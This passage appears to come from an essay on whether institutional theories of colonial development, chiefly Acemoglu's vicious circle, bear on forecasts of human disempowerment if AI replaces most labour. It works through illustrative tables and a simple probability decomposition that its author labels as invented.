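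The loss of that dependence could make extraction more attractive. In the earlier invented example, severe extraction gave a ruling group half of a total income of 30, which was less than the 20 out of 100 it received under inclusive rules. Now suppose that machines produce part of the output and work just as well under either set of rules:

| Share of output that depends on people | Total income under extractive rules | Ruling group's income, inclusive rules | Ruling group's income, extractive rules |
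|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 50% | 65 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 50 |

The ruling group starts to gain from extraction well before people become useless. If people produce a share h of output, the group gets 0.5 × (100 − 70h) under extractive rules, which is more than 20 once h falls below about 86 percent. This result assumes that machines keep working under bad rules. If investors feared that the government would seize their data centres, they would build fewer of them, and the ruling group would again lose by taking too much. But its members could protect one another's property and still exclude everyone else, as the planters of Barbados did.

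Colonial effects also took generations to appear, while the forecasts concern years or decades. Politics can respond faster, as the oil states show, but a long history of persistence is still poor evidence about the first ten years of a change, when people would have the best chance of reversing it.

Finally, most of the colonial studies measure income, which could rise quickly while fewer people hold power. Suppose output grows from 100 to 500 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 percent. Average income is five times as high, but total pay has fallen from 60 to 50. The usual ratings of institutions might not reveal the problem either, because a country that protected its AI companies perfectly would score very well on expropriation risk. Even if institutions explain most of the income gap between Nigeria and Chile, we could infer little from that about who would control an economy in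 which incomes were growing everywhere.

### What the rival theories imply

The rival theories matter because someone who loses confidence in Acemoglu's account has to put some confidence in another one. They were not written about AI either, so the implications for AI below are inferences.

The human-capital theory could lead to a pessimistic forecast. If skills no longer raise output, families and governments have less reason to pay for education. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin before AI can do the work, since few people will train for a job they think is about to disappear. But Lipset's argument about education was partly political. If educated people settle disputes by voting because of what they have learned rather than what they earn, they should keep doing so after their skills lose their market value. Democracy could then outlast the demand for educated workers by at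 least a generation, and for longer if people still valued education for its own sake.

Dictators may be able to choose good policies, but Glaeser and colleagues found that growth varied much more under autocrats than in stable democracies. If AI makes rulers less dependent on their people, living conditions may depend even more on who is in charge, as they did in Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

What modernization theory implies for AI depends on which part of it is right. An AI boom should make existing democracies safer if wealth itself keeps them alive, but if democracy depends on a middle class that earns its own living, AI could remove that support. Boix's reasons why the rich come to accept democracy also suggest that the effects might be mixed. An extra dollar of tax would matter even less to the enormously rich, which favours democracy, but inequality would probably rise, so voters would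 ask for more redistribution. Owners can easily move software and profits abroad to avoid tax, but data centres are almost as fixed as land.

The oil states are the countries that have become rich mainly without their citizens' labour, and most are dictatorships. This evidence so far favours the version of modernization theory in which work matters more than wealth for democracy. The main reason for doubt is Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil.

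Geography is of little use in forecasting AI-driven disempowerment. Cheap electricity and a cool climate may influence where companies build data centres, but not who controls them.

### How much the forecast depends on the vicious circle

A simple calculation shows how much the historical dispute should change someone's forecast. Let c be the probability that the vicious circle describes how power works. Let p₁ be the chance of lasting disempowerment if it does, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't, both on the assumption that AI replaces most human labour. The overall chance is

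P = c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀.

The numbers below are invented. They show what happens when someone's confidence in the circle falls by half:

| p₁ | p₀ | P if c = 0.8 | P if c = 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.04 |

The change in the forecast equals the fall in confidence multiplied by the difference between p₁ and p₀. In the first row, that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the second, it is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so even a severe critique of the colonial research would hardly affect the forecast.

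The more realistic row depends on why someone expects disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on competition and on people no longer being useful. Both could operate even if Acemoglu were wrong about why poor countries stay poor, so anyone who accepts Kulveit and colleagues' argument should set p₀ close to p₁. Drago and Laine's forecast depends more on a small group gaining wealth and using it to stay in power. Someone convinced only by that argument would choose a lower p₀, and evidence against the vicious circle would matter much more to their forecast.

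The formula also treats the circle as either true everywhere or false everywhere. It could be strong in a dictatorship that controls its own AI companies and weak in a country like Norway. A single value of c would then hide the most useful distinction. If good institutions also reinforce themselves, p₁ should be lower for an established democracy.

Acemoglu's own doubts affect a different number, the chance that AI replaces most human labour. If that chance is only 30 percent, and we ignore other routes to disempowerment, the 0.52 in the first row becomes 0.3 × 0.52, or about 0.16, and the 0.36 becomes about 0.11. Raising the chance to 60 percent would double both figures, which is a larger change than halving c makes in either row.
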